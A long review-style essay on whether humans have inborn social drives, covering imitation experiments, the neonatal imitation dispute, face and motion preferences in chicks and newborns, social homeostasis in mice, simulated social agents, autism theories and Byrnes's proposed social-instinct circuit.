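The higher the social noise, the less someone else's result changes a person's estimates. In the evolutionary simulations, where the best-scoring agents produced the next generation, social noise settled at about 3.2. If we simplify the model to a single observation of a single tile, someone else's result would move a person's estimate about a quarter of the way towards that result. Human participants whose choices fitted the model had an average social noise of about 12.6, which would move the estimate only about 7% of the way, so they relied on others less than would have been best.

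In the first experiment, with 128 people, this model fitted better than decision biasing or value shaping. When someone else found a lot of salt, participants became more likely to try the same tile, but the increase was larger for the tiles next to it. Value shaping predicts an increase only for the same tile. Some of this could have happened without copying, because the grids were similar. A second experiment, with 132 people, therefore included rounds in which participants couldn't see one another's grids. The pattern was stronger when they could see them.

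Witt and colleagues also ran a version in which the correlation between grids was only about 0.1, and there a model that ignored other people fitted best. People who found copying itself strongly rewarding should have kept doing it, so this suggests that copying depended mainly on how useful it was. It doesn't rule out a weak reward for copying that the points outweighed.

Value shaping can still be correct for the situation Najar and colleagues studied. Witt and colleagues show that value shaping and their own model make the same predictions when everyone has the same rewards, there are no neighbouring options to generalise to, and others' results are as reliable as one's own. Participants in Witt and colleagues' study also saw how much salt the others found, so they had much less need to treat a choice alone as a reward.

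### Why do children copy pointless steps?

The adults in these experiments mostly copied when it helped. Children sometimes copy steps that obviously don't help, which psychologists call overimitation. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some unnecessary steps. When the box was transparent, so that these steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them but the children tended to copy them.

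Davis, Redshaw and colleagues note in *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (2021) that other great apes usually reproduce the result of an action, while children faithfully copy the action itself. This may help explain why human traditions are so varied. A child who copies every step can learn a technique without understanding why it works.

Overimitation has at least three possible explanations other than a copying reward, although it looks like good evidence for one because it takes time and effort and brings no extra prize. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argue that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, they automatically take each step to be necessary. In their experiments, children kept copying pointless steps even after being directly warned not to. On this view, children copy because they are mistaken about how the object works, so they don't need to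 enjoy copying.

Children might also copy because they want the adult to like them, or because they think they are learning the proper way to do something. In that case, the reward comes from approval or belonging, and copying is only a way to get it. Finally, copying every step might be a habit that usually works well, because most of what adults show children has a purpose. The DeepMind agent that followed an anti-expert had a similar habit.

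These explanations make different predictions. A child who copies the extra steps because of a mistaken belief about the box should stop once they understand it, and a child seeking approval should copy less when nobody will find out. A child who finds copying rewarding should continue in both cases, at least while the extra steps take little effort. A child who copies out of habit could also continue for a while, but should copy less after enough experience with boxes on which the extra steps are useless.

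### Do newborn babies imitate?

Children old enough to open puzzle boxes have had years to learn that copying is useful, so many researchers have looked to newborns for evidence that imitation is inborn. In 1977, Meltzoff and Moore reported that babies in their first weeks copied adults' facial expressions and hand movements. In 1982, Field and colleagues reported that babies a few days old copied facial expressions. These results were surprising because babies can't see their own faces. To copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, a baby has to match a movement it sees to one it can only feel, so it would need an inborn solution to the correspondence problem.

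Other researchers often failed to find the effect. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* cites a review by Anisfeld in which 63% of the tests showed no imitation. Even for sticking out the tongue, the gesture with the best evidence, 48% of experiments showed none.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks old. Each time, an adult showed the baby 11 things for a minute each, with pauses. Nine were gestures, such as sticking out the tongue, smiling, grasping or saying "mmm". The other two used objects, such as a spoon poking out of a tube.

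Most earlier studies had compared a gesture with only one or two others. With 10 comparisons for each gesture, Oostenbroek and colleagues could check whether babies were copying a particular gesture or just reacting to something interesting. At one week, the babies stuck out their tongues more often when an adult did so than when an adult opened their mouth. With only that comparison, researchers would have reported imitation. But the babies stuck out their tongues about as often when they saw a happy face. At each of the four ages, babies made none of the nine gestures significantly more often when they saw it than in all 10 other conditions.

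### The reply from researchers who think newborns imitate

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, list 11 flaws in this study. They argue that 11 demonstrations in a row would tire a newborn, that some babies were drowsy, and that newborns can't physically make some of the sounds. They also think the demonstrations were too short, since babies saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds in total. In an earlier review of 23 studies, every study that showed gestures for at least 60 seconds found imitation, but only 31% of those that showed them for 40 seconds or less did.

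Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the same data, comparing the babies' response to an adult sticking out their tongue with the average of the other 10 conditions rather than with each one separately. At all four ages, the babies stuck out their tongues significantly more when they saw an adult do it. Of the 40 individual comparisons, 39 went in the direction imitation predicts. Meltzoff and colleagues point out that even if the effect were real, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it in each comparison would be expected to find it in only eight out of 10.

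This is a fair criticism of the original test, but the new test has the opposite weakness. Suppose babies don't imitate, but stick out their tongues 0.8 times per trial when they see any silent, moving face and 0.4 times otherwise. Three of the 10 comparison conditions showed a silent, moving face, so the average across those 10 would be (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.52. The babies would appear to imitate because their response to the tongue would be higher, at 0.8. Oostenbroek and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation. One problem with it is that babies stuck out their tongues less often when an adult said "mmm", even though the adult's face was moving then too.

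*Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour*, a 2020 follow-up to the longitudinal study, calls the new analysis statistically liberal. It also found that babies' apparent imitation didn't predict their later social behaviour. That counts against the idea that newborn imitation is a foundation for later social skills, though newborns could still imitate even if those skills don't depend on it.

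Positive results have continued to appear. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, found that 42 babies up to three days old copied tongue, head and finger movements. But Davis and colleagues note that the study had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating a gesture, and average demonstration times ranged from 192 to 359 seconds. An experimenter who unconsciously waited for a match before stopping would make imitation look more common than it was.

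### What the combined studies show

Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies made a gesture 0.68 standard deviations more often after seeing it, which is a fairly large effect. But the effect varied greatly between studies. None of 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had thought important, such as how long the demonstrations lasted, explained why.

The research group did explain some of the variation in results. Six of 16 groups consistently found imitation in newborns and the others didn't. Small, imprecise studies also tended to report the largest effects, which often happens when researchers leave negative results unpublished. Davis and colleagues conclude that either the six groups do something important that nobody has identified, or newborns don't imitate and the positive results come from flexible methods and selective reporting.

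Neither side is neutral. All seven of these researchers had worked on the 2016 study, which supplied 225 of the 336 results, and the re-analysis team included several people who had reported newborn imitation. Davis and colleagues recommend a large study run by laboratories with no position on the question. Testing older babies with the 11-gesture procedure would also help. Meltzoff and colleagues predict that even one-year-olds would fail it, and if they did, the newborns' failure would be weak evidence against newborn imitation.

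The evidence that newborns have a general ability to imitate is weak. They may stick out their tongues in response to seeing someone else do it, but this could be a reflex or a sign of excitement. Even true imitation would show only that newborns can match what they see, not that they find matching rewarding, since the response could be automatic, like blinking at a puff of air.

### Is imitation a cultural invention?

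The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks children learn to imitate. In *Imitation* (2016), a commentary on the 2016 study, she argues that the study's results show the ability isn't inborn. She developed the idea in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), where she argues that several distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation, are "gadgets" that people acquire through culture, just as they learn to read.

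Heyes's explanation relies on ordinary associative learning. A baby that opens its hand sees the hand open and feels the movement at the same time. After many repetitions, seeing a hand open is enough to prompt the movement. Faces are harder, because the baby can't see its own. But parents often copy their babies, so a baby that sticks out its tongue may see a parent do the same and link the sight to the feeling. Mirrors, and games in which people move together, can provide the same experience. If she is right, each child learns to solve the correspondence problem.

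One reply is that some babies may imitate too early to have learned the links. According to *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques*, Meltzoff and Moore found babies matching gestures within minutes of birth. However, this reply depends on evidence about newborns that is disputed.

An ability can be absent at birth and still be largely inborn, as with walking. Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may first appear at about six to eight months, and that both inborn and environmental influences contribute to it. The 2016 result therefore counts against an imitation mechanism that works from birth, but not against one that matures later.

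Heyes's theory also explains how children become able to copy more fully than it explains why they want to. She accepts that people inherit some social tendencies, such as paying attention to faces and responding strongly to social rewards. A child with those tendencies might learn to copy because adults smile when the child does so. Alternatively, the motive could be inborn even though the skill is learned, as may be the case for song in young zebra finches. But nobody has shown that children have a similar internal reward for copying people.

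## Are people born with drives to attend to and affect others?

Even if children have to learn to copy, they could be born with simpler social drives, such as a drive to look at people or to get a response from them. There is good evidence that newborns attend more to faces than to some other patterns, although the best-controlled experiments used chicks. It is much less clear that babies are born wanting to affect other people.

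### Newborn babies and chicks turn towards faces

In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) gave babies and chicks the same choice. Thirteen babies, one to five days old, saw a photograph of a woman's face beside a scrambled version with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

The babies could have learned to like faces in their first days, but the 40 chicks had never seen one. They hatched in darkness and lived alone, and the researchers covered their heads when handling them. On its second day of life, each chick spent six minutes in a runway with a picture at each end.

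| | Babies | Chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that were towards the face | 61% | 59% |
| Share of time looking at the face (babies) or near it (chicks) | 78% | 71% |
| How far that time was above 50%, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Of the 40 chicks, 29 went to the face first. The effect is smaller in chicks because individual chicks varied more.

A scrambled picture doesn't look like an object, so this test can't show that faces are more attractive than other objects. But in earlier experiments, newborns looked longer at a simple drawing of a face than at the same drawing with its features upside down, and chicks preferred face-like drawings to other symmetrical patterns. The preference is very broad, though, since chicks approached a stuffed duck or polecat as readily as a stuffed hen.

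### They also prefer the way living things move

People can recognise that an animal is walking just from moving dots that mark its joints. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed animations of 13 dots to 765 chicks that had hatched in the dark. Each chick chose once between two animations.

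The chicks preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random or rotated together like a solid object. But they showed no preference between the hen and a walking cat, a potential predator, or between the hen and a version in which each dot moved as before but from a different starting position, so that the dots no longer formed a hen. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others don't. Almost all animals with backbones move this way.

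*A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby* (Simion, Regolin and Bulf, 2008) found a similar preference in two-day-old babies. According to National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*, the 18 babies spent about two-thirds of their time looking at the hen rather than the random dots. Like chicks, newborns show no preference between an intact walker and a scrambled one.

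The evidence in babies is less consistent than in chicks. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) found that four-day-olds preferred a single dot moving unnaturally to one moving naturally, perhaps because the unnatural movement surprised them. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* describes an experiment by Fox and McDaniel (1982) in which two-month-olds looked equally at dots moving like a walking person and at other moving dots, but four- and six-month-olds preferred an upright walker to an upside-down one.

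Interest in still pictures of faces has a similar gap. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies find no preference for faces between one and three months, and that the preference returns after about three and a half months. Young babies are hard to test, so some studies may have missed a preference. But we would also expect a gap if an early reflex fades before a learned interest replaces it.

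### A simple detector could guide a general learner

In 1991, Morton and Johnson proposed that two systems produce our interest in faces. An inborn detector, which they called CONSPEC, directs a baby's attention to anything roughly face-like, such as three dark blobs in a triangle on a paler oval. A second system, CONLERN, then learns the details of particular faces.

The detector doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a baby would look at faces 10% of the time without it and 40% with it. The learning system then gets four times as much experience of faces, even if the detector sometimes responds to a light switch. A chick's detector can't tell a hen from a cat, but a newly hatched chick is much more likely to meet its mother. The brainstem circuit for detecting speech that Byrnes proposes would work the same way.

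A rival explanation is that newborns have no face detector and faces happen to suit a general visual system. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) describes an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face areas in the brain and showed no interest in faces. This seems to count against an inborn detector. However, Rosa Salva and colleagues cite an experiment in which macaques with no experience of faces preferred both human and monkey faces to objects.

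Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that long deprivation might itself disrupt development. They found stronger evidence in chicks that had never seen a face. Some of the chicks' brain cells responded strongly to a face-like pattern and much less to the same pattern upside down. This shows that a brain can have such a detector without experience of faces, but it doesn't show that human brains have one.

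### Is the detector in the superior colliculus?

Many researchers place the human detector in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct eye movements. It gets some signals straight from the eye, so it could work in newborns before the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has matured.

In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) recorded 222 cells in the superior colliculus of two adult macaques as they viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, food and man-made objects. Within 50 milliseconds, the cells responded more to faces than to anything else. By 60 milliseconds, a program could use their activity to classify pictures as face or non-face with about 80% accuracy. Face areas in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond.

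The researchers then temporarily switched off the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The cells almost stopped responding to pictures, so the fast response seems to depend on the cortex. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, the psychologist Vlad Ayzenberg says the same experiment in newborn monkeys would have settled how the ability develops. The pathways in adults may differ from those at birth.

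The proposal has other problems. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, cells in the monkey superior colliculus responded about equally to upright and upside-down face patterns, whereas human newborns prefer upright ones. EEG recordings from babies one to four days old suggest that the cortex already contributes. Lunghi and Di Giorgio (2024), in *I like the way you move*, consider the brain basis of newborns' preference for living movement almost speculative.

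### Looking at something doesn't mean finding it rewarding

A baby could turn towards faces by reflex, as people turn towards a loud bang, without getting any reward from seeing them. Such a reflex would still give the baby plenty to learn from. The equivalent in an artificial agent would be a rule that points its camera at other agents without adding to its reward.

Looking time can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers interpreted longer looking as a preference when babies watched the walking hen, but as surprise when they watched the unnatural dot. A better test is whether a baby will change its behaviour to get something.

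In DeCasper and Fifer (1980), ten babies less than three days old sucked on a dummy and heard a recording of either their mother or another woman, depending on how they timed their bursts of sucking. Eight of the ten shifted their timing in the direction that produced their mother's voice, so the voice was rewarding and didn't just catch their attention. But babies hear their mothers before birth, so they may have liked the voice because it was familiar. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they were born finding people in general rewarding.

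### Do babies want to affect people, or anything they can control?

Babies enjoy controlling things that aren't alive. Watson and Ramey (1972) gave eight-week-old babies a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads against a pillow. Over two weeks, these babies pressed more often, but babies whose mobile turned regardless of what they did showed no increase. Mothers reported that the babies who controlled the mobile smiled and cooed at it.

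Watson suggested that people become important to babies because they are so good at playing this kind of game, rather than the game being enjoyable because people play it. This fits Cannell's view that children learn to influence people out of a general desire for control.

The still-face procedure, which Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978, seems to show a more social response. A parent plays normally with a baby, then looks at them with a blank face for a few minutes without responding. Babies often try to get the parent's attention back. They then smile less, look away more and become upset. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) showed newborns a video of a smiling face partly to avoid this kind of distress.

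A blank face removes the parent's smile and voice as well as the baby's influence over the parent. Murray and Trevarthen (1985) tried to isolate the effect of losing influence by having mothers and their six- to 12-week-old babies interact over a video link, then replaying the mother's half of the conversation to the baby. The baby saw the same smiles and heard the same voice, but the mother was no longer responding to what the baby did. The babies became less engaged and more distressed. Nadel and colleagues (1999) also found this in two-month-olds, but Rochat and colleagues (1998) did not.

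Even if the effect is real, it doesn't require a special reward for influencing people. When a parent stops responding, nothing the baby does changes what the parent does. A baby rewarded for influencing people would lose that reward, but a baby that simply wanted control over what happens next would also lose some control. Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990) found that babies a few months old showed more anger when pulling a string no longer turned on a picture and music.

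To show that babies have a specifically social drive, researchers would need to compare how babies respond to a person and to a machine when both give them equal control. They would also need to rule out learning, since a two-month-old has already spent weeks with people who respond to its smiles and cries.

Experiments on being imitated come closer to giving children equal control over both adults they are choosing between. Meltzoff (1990) sat 14-month-olds opposite two adults. Both adults acted whenever the child did, but only one copied what the child was doing. The children looked and smiled more at the one who copied them. Sauciuc and colleagues (2020) reported a similar preference in six-month-olds. So babies seem to prefer being copied to just getting a response. This preference resembles the reward for being imitated in Fernando and colleagues' simulation, but babies could have learned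 it, because parents often copy them during enjoyable games.

### In mice, the need for company works like hunger

Hunger grows while an animal goes without food and fades as it eats. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in adult female mice's need for company (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*). They kept the mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought, although the effect stopped growing after about five days. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up.

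All six strains of mice showed the effect, but its size varied a lot, so genes seem to affect how strong the need is. Isolated mice didn't explore objects more or seem more anxious, so they weren't just restless.

The researchers then looked for the source of this need in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and thirst. They found two groups of cells:

- Isolation cells were active when a mouse was alone and quickly went quiet when it had company. Activating them made mice seek contact even if they lived in a group, and switching them off reduced contact after isolation.
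- Reunion cells became active when mice met again. Activating them made isolated mice seek less contact, as if they had already had enough.

Mice avoided a chamber where the researchers activated their isolation cells, and preferred one where the researchers activated their reunion cells. This suggests that mice find being alone unpleasant and company a relief. Reunions also released dopamine in a brain area involved in reward. These findings are much stronger evidence of a social reward than an animal looking at or approaching others.

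The evidence that reunion cells produce satisfaction is less complete. Switching them off didn't make mice seek contact for longer, perhaps because the researchers missed some of the cells or because other parts of the brain also signal that a mouse has had enough contact.

Touch was the most important signal. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a divider, but not touch them, sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but a bare tunnel made no difference. Soft cloth also quietened more than 90% of the isolation cells. So part of the need for contact responds to soft touch, which usually comes from another mouse but doesn't have to. Of the two strains studied most closely, the less sociable one didn't prefer the cloth tunnel, so touch may matter less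 in some mice.

Tomova and colleagues (2020) found some similar evidence in people. They had 40 adults spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After isolation, participants reported craving company, and a midbrain region rich in dopamine cells responded more to pictures of people socialising. After fasting, it responded more to pictures of food. This shows that adults can crave company much as they crave food, but it doesn't show that the craving is inborn. Nobody has recorded from individual isolation cells in people. People can feel lonely in a crowd, which a lack of touch alone can't easily explain.

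### Artificial agents that need company

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, built simulated animals with a need for company. Each had two internal levels, called Energy and Socialness, which it tried to keep near a target. The strength of each motive was:

motive = (target − current level) × (1 + availability)

Suppose an agent's Socialness is 0.5, its target Socialness is 0.8 and the availability of partners is 0.5. Its motive to approach another agent is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. If its Energy is 0.6, its target Energy is 0.7 and the availability of food is 1, its motive to eat is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it seeks company. Once its Socialness reaches 0.8, its motive to approach others is zero, however many are nearby.

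Keeping a level near a fixed target is called homeostasis. In allostasis, the target itself can change to suit the conditions. Khan compared three versions of the agent in groups of six:

- Homeostatic agents had fixed targets.
- Allostatic agents lowered their target for Energy as a stress signal rose.
- Social allostatic agents did this too, and friendly contact also made them harder to stress and less concerned with rank.

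The food supply was steady in one world and changed gradually or suddenly in the others. On average, allostatic agents survived about 13% longer than homeostatic ones, and social allostatic agents about 29% longer.

All three versions had the same need for company, so the experiment doesn't show that having such a need helps. The target for Socialness stayed at 0.8, and agents died only when they ran out of energy, so loneliness couldn't kill them directly. The results are about the benefits of adjusting to stress and scarcity.

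A stressed agent could also raise its Socialness either by grooming a lower-ranked neighbour or by attacking it. A designer who copied this drive would have the same problem as with the influence reward, which an agent can earn by helping or by harming.

### Most engineered social rewards never run out

An agent gets the same influence reward for the thousandth change in a neighbour's behaviour as for the first, if the changes are equally large. The joint-attention reward and a simple imitation bonus also do not shrink with repetition. An agent that has had plenty of company therefore has as much reason to seek more as one that has been alone.

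Suppose instead that an agent's social level is 0.3 below its target. Each step it spends with others halves the remaining gap, and its reward is the amount by which the gap shrinks. It earns 0.15, then 0.075, then 0.0375, and never more than 0.3 in total. With a constant bonus of 0.1 per step, its total would pass 0.3 by the fourth step and keep growing. As its reward shrinks, the agent that followed its neighbour to a barren corner of the orchard would soon have a reason to go back to collecting apples.

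An agent built this way could earn the reward repeatedly by leaving, letting the gap grow and coming back. The designer can prevent this by taking away reward as the gap grows. The unpleasant signal from isolation cells may do something similar in mice, since a mouse that left its group to enjoy the reunion would have to suffer the isolation first.

Triesch and colleagues' simulated infant lost interest only in whatever it was looking at and could go straight to another interesting thing, whereas a mouse that has had enough company loses interest in further contact in general. The mouse experiments measured only this need for contact, so they don't show that a drive to influence or copy others would also fade with use.

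### Does autism involve a weaker social drive?

If people have an inborn social reward, it might be weaker in some people than in others. Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012) used this idea to explain autism. According to their social-motivation theory, autistic children pay less attention to people and find company less rewarding, so they get less practice at understanding others.

Some evidence suggests that attention to others differs early in autism. Lunghi and Di Giorgio report unusual attention to how living things move in newborns and four-month-olds with a high risk of autism, but they call using such differences to predict autism controversial. Jones and Klin (2013) found that babies later diagnosed with autism looked at people's eyes about as much as other babies at two months, but did so less and less over the next four months. This pattern could fit a weak reward, if a reflex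 starts babies looking at people and a reward is needed to keep them interested, but it doesn't fit a face detector that is missing from birth.

Richard Krauzlis suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit* that a weaker preference for faces in the superior colliculus might play a role in autism. This is speculation from work on typical adult monkeys, and the neurologist Alexander Cohen told The Transmitter that it was far too early to say how the work would help autism research.

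It is also unclear whether any difference in reward is specifically social. Clements and colleagues (2018) combined brain-imaging studies and found that autistic people responded differently from non-autistic people to both social and non-social rewards.

Jaswal and Akhtar (2019) object that researchers often mistake unusual social behaviour for a lack of interest. An autistic person might avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable or makes listening harder, and many autistic people say that they want friends and feel lonely. In Khan's model, an agent that can't find a suitable partner has little contact but a strong motive to seek it, so the amount of contact is a poor measure of the need for it. A more direct test of the theory would measure how much autistic and non-autistic people, after time alone, want company of a kind they find comfortable.

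## Do these rewards belong in a specification of human social instincts?

People probably have some inborn social drives, but the evidence so far reveals little about how a brain computes them. A specification would describe the computation precisely enough to code and test. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, wants an account of social drives as concrete as the one he gives for hunger. When an animal is short of food, one group of cells in the hypothalamus produces a feeling of hunger, makes food rewarding, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

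In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he asks for readable pseudocode that fits people's behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and could run on real neurons. To judge the three social rewards, we can turn this into four requirements:

- A brain must be able to compute the reward from signals it has at birth, or from signals it can learn with their help.
- The reward must respond to things a person learns about later, such as jobs, jokes and insults.
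- An agent with the reward must end up behaving as people do in everyday life, including when they behave badly.
- The specification must make predictions that could turn out to be false.

### The grounding problem

Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies Ana is stupid, and Ana feels hurt. To understand the remark, Ana has to know who Rita is, how English works and what politics is about, all of which she learned after she was born.

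Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits laid down by genes and supplies the rewards. Ana's understanding of the remark is an unlabeled pattern of activity in the learning subsystem, so her genes can't specify a connection from "Rita thinks I'm stupid" to the circuit that makes it hurt. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

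It doesn't help much that different areas of the cortex specialise in different kinds of information. "Jun says Xiu thinks I'm cute" and "Jun says Fang thinks I'm cute" involve the same kinds of information, but they could produce very different feelings.

Learning alone doesn't solve the problem either, because a learning algorithm could connect the pattern to the hurt feeling only if it had a signal for when that feeling was the right response. Another possibility is that the cortex does contain inborn concepts of people and their opinions. Byrnes acknowledges this but doesn't think it is right.

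Engineers rarely face this problem, because their training programs supply the labels. The program that calculates an influence reward already has a record of which network belongs to agent B and which action B took.

Young geese may solve an easy version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to something it sees, usually its mother, and then follows it around. If its mother is absent, it may attach itself to a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that this could work as follows:

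1. A crude detector in the midbrain fires when something roughly mother-like is in view.
2. This signal trains a predictor to fire in response to whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. After the critical period, the predictor stops learning.
4. The predictor's output travels along a fixed path to the steering subsystem, which rewards the gosling for being near whatever makes the predictor fire.

The genes only have to specify the detector, the training period and the path, not any particular goose. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he has not read deeply about imprinting, but it shows how a crude inborn signal could give meaning to something learned later.

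### How could a brain read someone else's feelings?

Byrnes published his proposal about people in 2024, and the third version of its preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared in May 2026. The proposal begins with inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. He suggests that they all switch on a shared signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species).

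Predictors then extend this signal to situations where nobody is in view. Suppose Ana hears Ben's name and her predictor outputs 0.2. Ben then walks in, and the detectors set the signal to 1. The error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the predictor adjusts its connections to reduce this error. In time, Ben's name alone can switch on the signal, even if he is in another country.

The predictor's output can also trigger a reward or a punishment by itself. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) that if only a visible spider caused a negative reward, a frightened person could get relief by closing their eyes. A predictor that responds to the belief that a spider is nearby prevents this. Because predictors can respond to beliefs, Ana can also feel a rush of pleasure when she realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

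Attention determines what the predictors learn. Suppose Ana is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs past. If her predictor learned from what she was thinking about at that moment, she might become afraid of the singer. Byrnes proposes that the spider detector forces her attention onto the spider before the predictor learns.

The last ingredient is a brief reading of another person's feelings. Ana's brain has a predictor that has learned from her own experience which patterns in her cortex go with pleasure. These patterns normally reflect the state of her own body. When she notices Ben, the "thinking of a conspecific" signal draws her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second, and the patterns shift to match her thoughts about Ben. If he looks happy, the pattern for pleasure becomes active and the predictor fires. Her steering subsystem then has one signal for pleasure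 and one for another person at the same time, which together indicate that someone else seems pleased.

The predictor has to stop learning during these moments. Ben's pleasure doesn't put Ana's body into a state of pleasure, so if the predictor kept learning, each reading would count as an error and it would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings. In Byrnes's scheme, it learns only while Ana is attending to her own body.

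This mechanism works only for feelings. If Ana imagines that Ben is looking at a saxophone, her steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has no signal for saxophones. Byrnes therefore expects social instincts to respond to what other people seem to feel, not directly to what they see or think. If he is right, people could not have an inborn reward for looking at the same saxophone as someone else.

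### One circuit for compassion and the wish to be liked

Byrnes then proposes a circuit that turns these readings into rewards. He describes it in words and diagrams, but we can simplify it to a formula:

social reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Importance is the sudden rise in Ana's physiological arousal when she notices someone. Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and apparent pleasure is negative if the person seems to be suffering. The numbers in the table are invented.

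| Whom Ana notices | Importance | Friendliness | Apparent pleasure | Ana's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend in pain | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Her boss, looking pleased | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| A rival in pain | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

Ana has a reason to help her friend because the friend's pain gives her a negative reward, but she enjoys her rival's pain. Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets friendliness, but suggests that people who are around when good things happen tend to become friends.

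Byrnes argues that the circuit makes Ana want to be liked, even though nothing in the formula refers to what other people think of her. In his account, the circuit responds especially strongly when someone looks her in the eye, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about her. Much of her reward therefore comes from people feeling pleased while they think about her, and she learns to want that.

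*Social drives 1* sorts the results into four kinds of reward. These kinds are names for situations in which the same circuit fires, so people don't need a separate circuit for each.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: Ana wants them to be happy | Approval reward: Ana wants them to like and admire her |
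| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: Ana wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: Ana wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks sympathy and the wish for approval vary separately, even if one circuit produces both, because people differ in what sets the circuit off. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would get most of her social reward while others were thinking about her. She should grow up caring more about approval than about other people's happiness. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

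He also used to think that people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks the desire depends on how important an encounter feels. His nine-year-old son badly wanted to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

### Which parts are speculative?

Byrnes becomes less confident as the proposal goes on. He is very confident about the two subsystems, the inborn detectors and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the roles of attention and the brief readings of feelings. He calls his examples of specific social instincts, including the circuit for compassion and approval, much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

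Even the parts Byrnes is confident about need more evidence. In adult monkeys, the fast response to faces in the superior colliculus seems to depend on the cortex, and he isn't sure that the human detectors are in the colliculus. He doesn't know which cells represent friends and enemies. He suggests looking for the "thinking of a conspecific" signal by finding the cells that detect faces, tracing their outputs and testing each target.

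Animals can help one another without such a circuit. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed other rats from restraints only when the two were on friendly terms. This fits Byrnes's circuit, but he points out that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

Byrnes argues that the wish to be liked is inborn, partly from everyday observation. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them nothing else. Many adults would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. The wish also seems nearly absent in some psychopaths, and Byrnes expects inborn drives to vary more between people than useful learned strategies do.

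These observations count against the idea that people work out the benefits of approval each time. But the desire for approval could still be learned and persist after it stops being useful, and learned tastes can also vary a great deal. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes criticises the related theory that people genetically inherit motives specialised for following rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead.

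The circuit predicts some unattractive behaviour that a specification ought to reproduce. If a friend's suffering gives Ana a negative reward, she can reduce that negative reward by helping, by looking away, or by persuading herself that the friend is unimportant, is really an enemy or isn't suffering much. To explain why people sometimes keep attending to a suffering friend, Byrnes suggests that they enjoy imagining how compassionate they look, that anxiety holds their attention, and that other drives such as love contribute.

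The theory involves so many forces that it could explain almost any outcome. One reader complained that approval could explain so many kinds of behaviour that it was unclear what the theory predicted.

Another reader asked how a wish for approval could lead people to start punishing rule-breakers. Punishing a liar wins Ana approval only if others already see punishment as a sign that she values honesty. Byrnes replied that people get angry at those who make their lives worse, and observers learn what this anger means. Ana can then show that she values honesty by getting angry at liars. This is plausible, but Byrnes has not worked out how the circuit comes to treat a friend who does harm as an enemy.

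### Attention needs a detector, but perhaps not a reward

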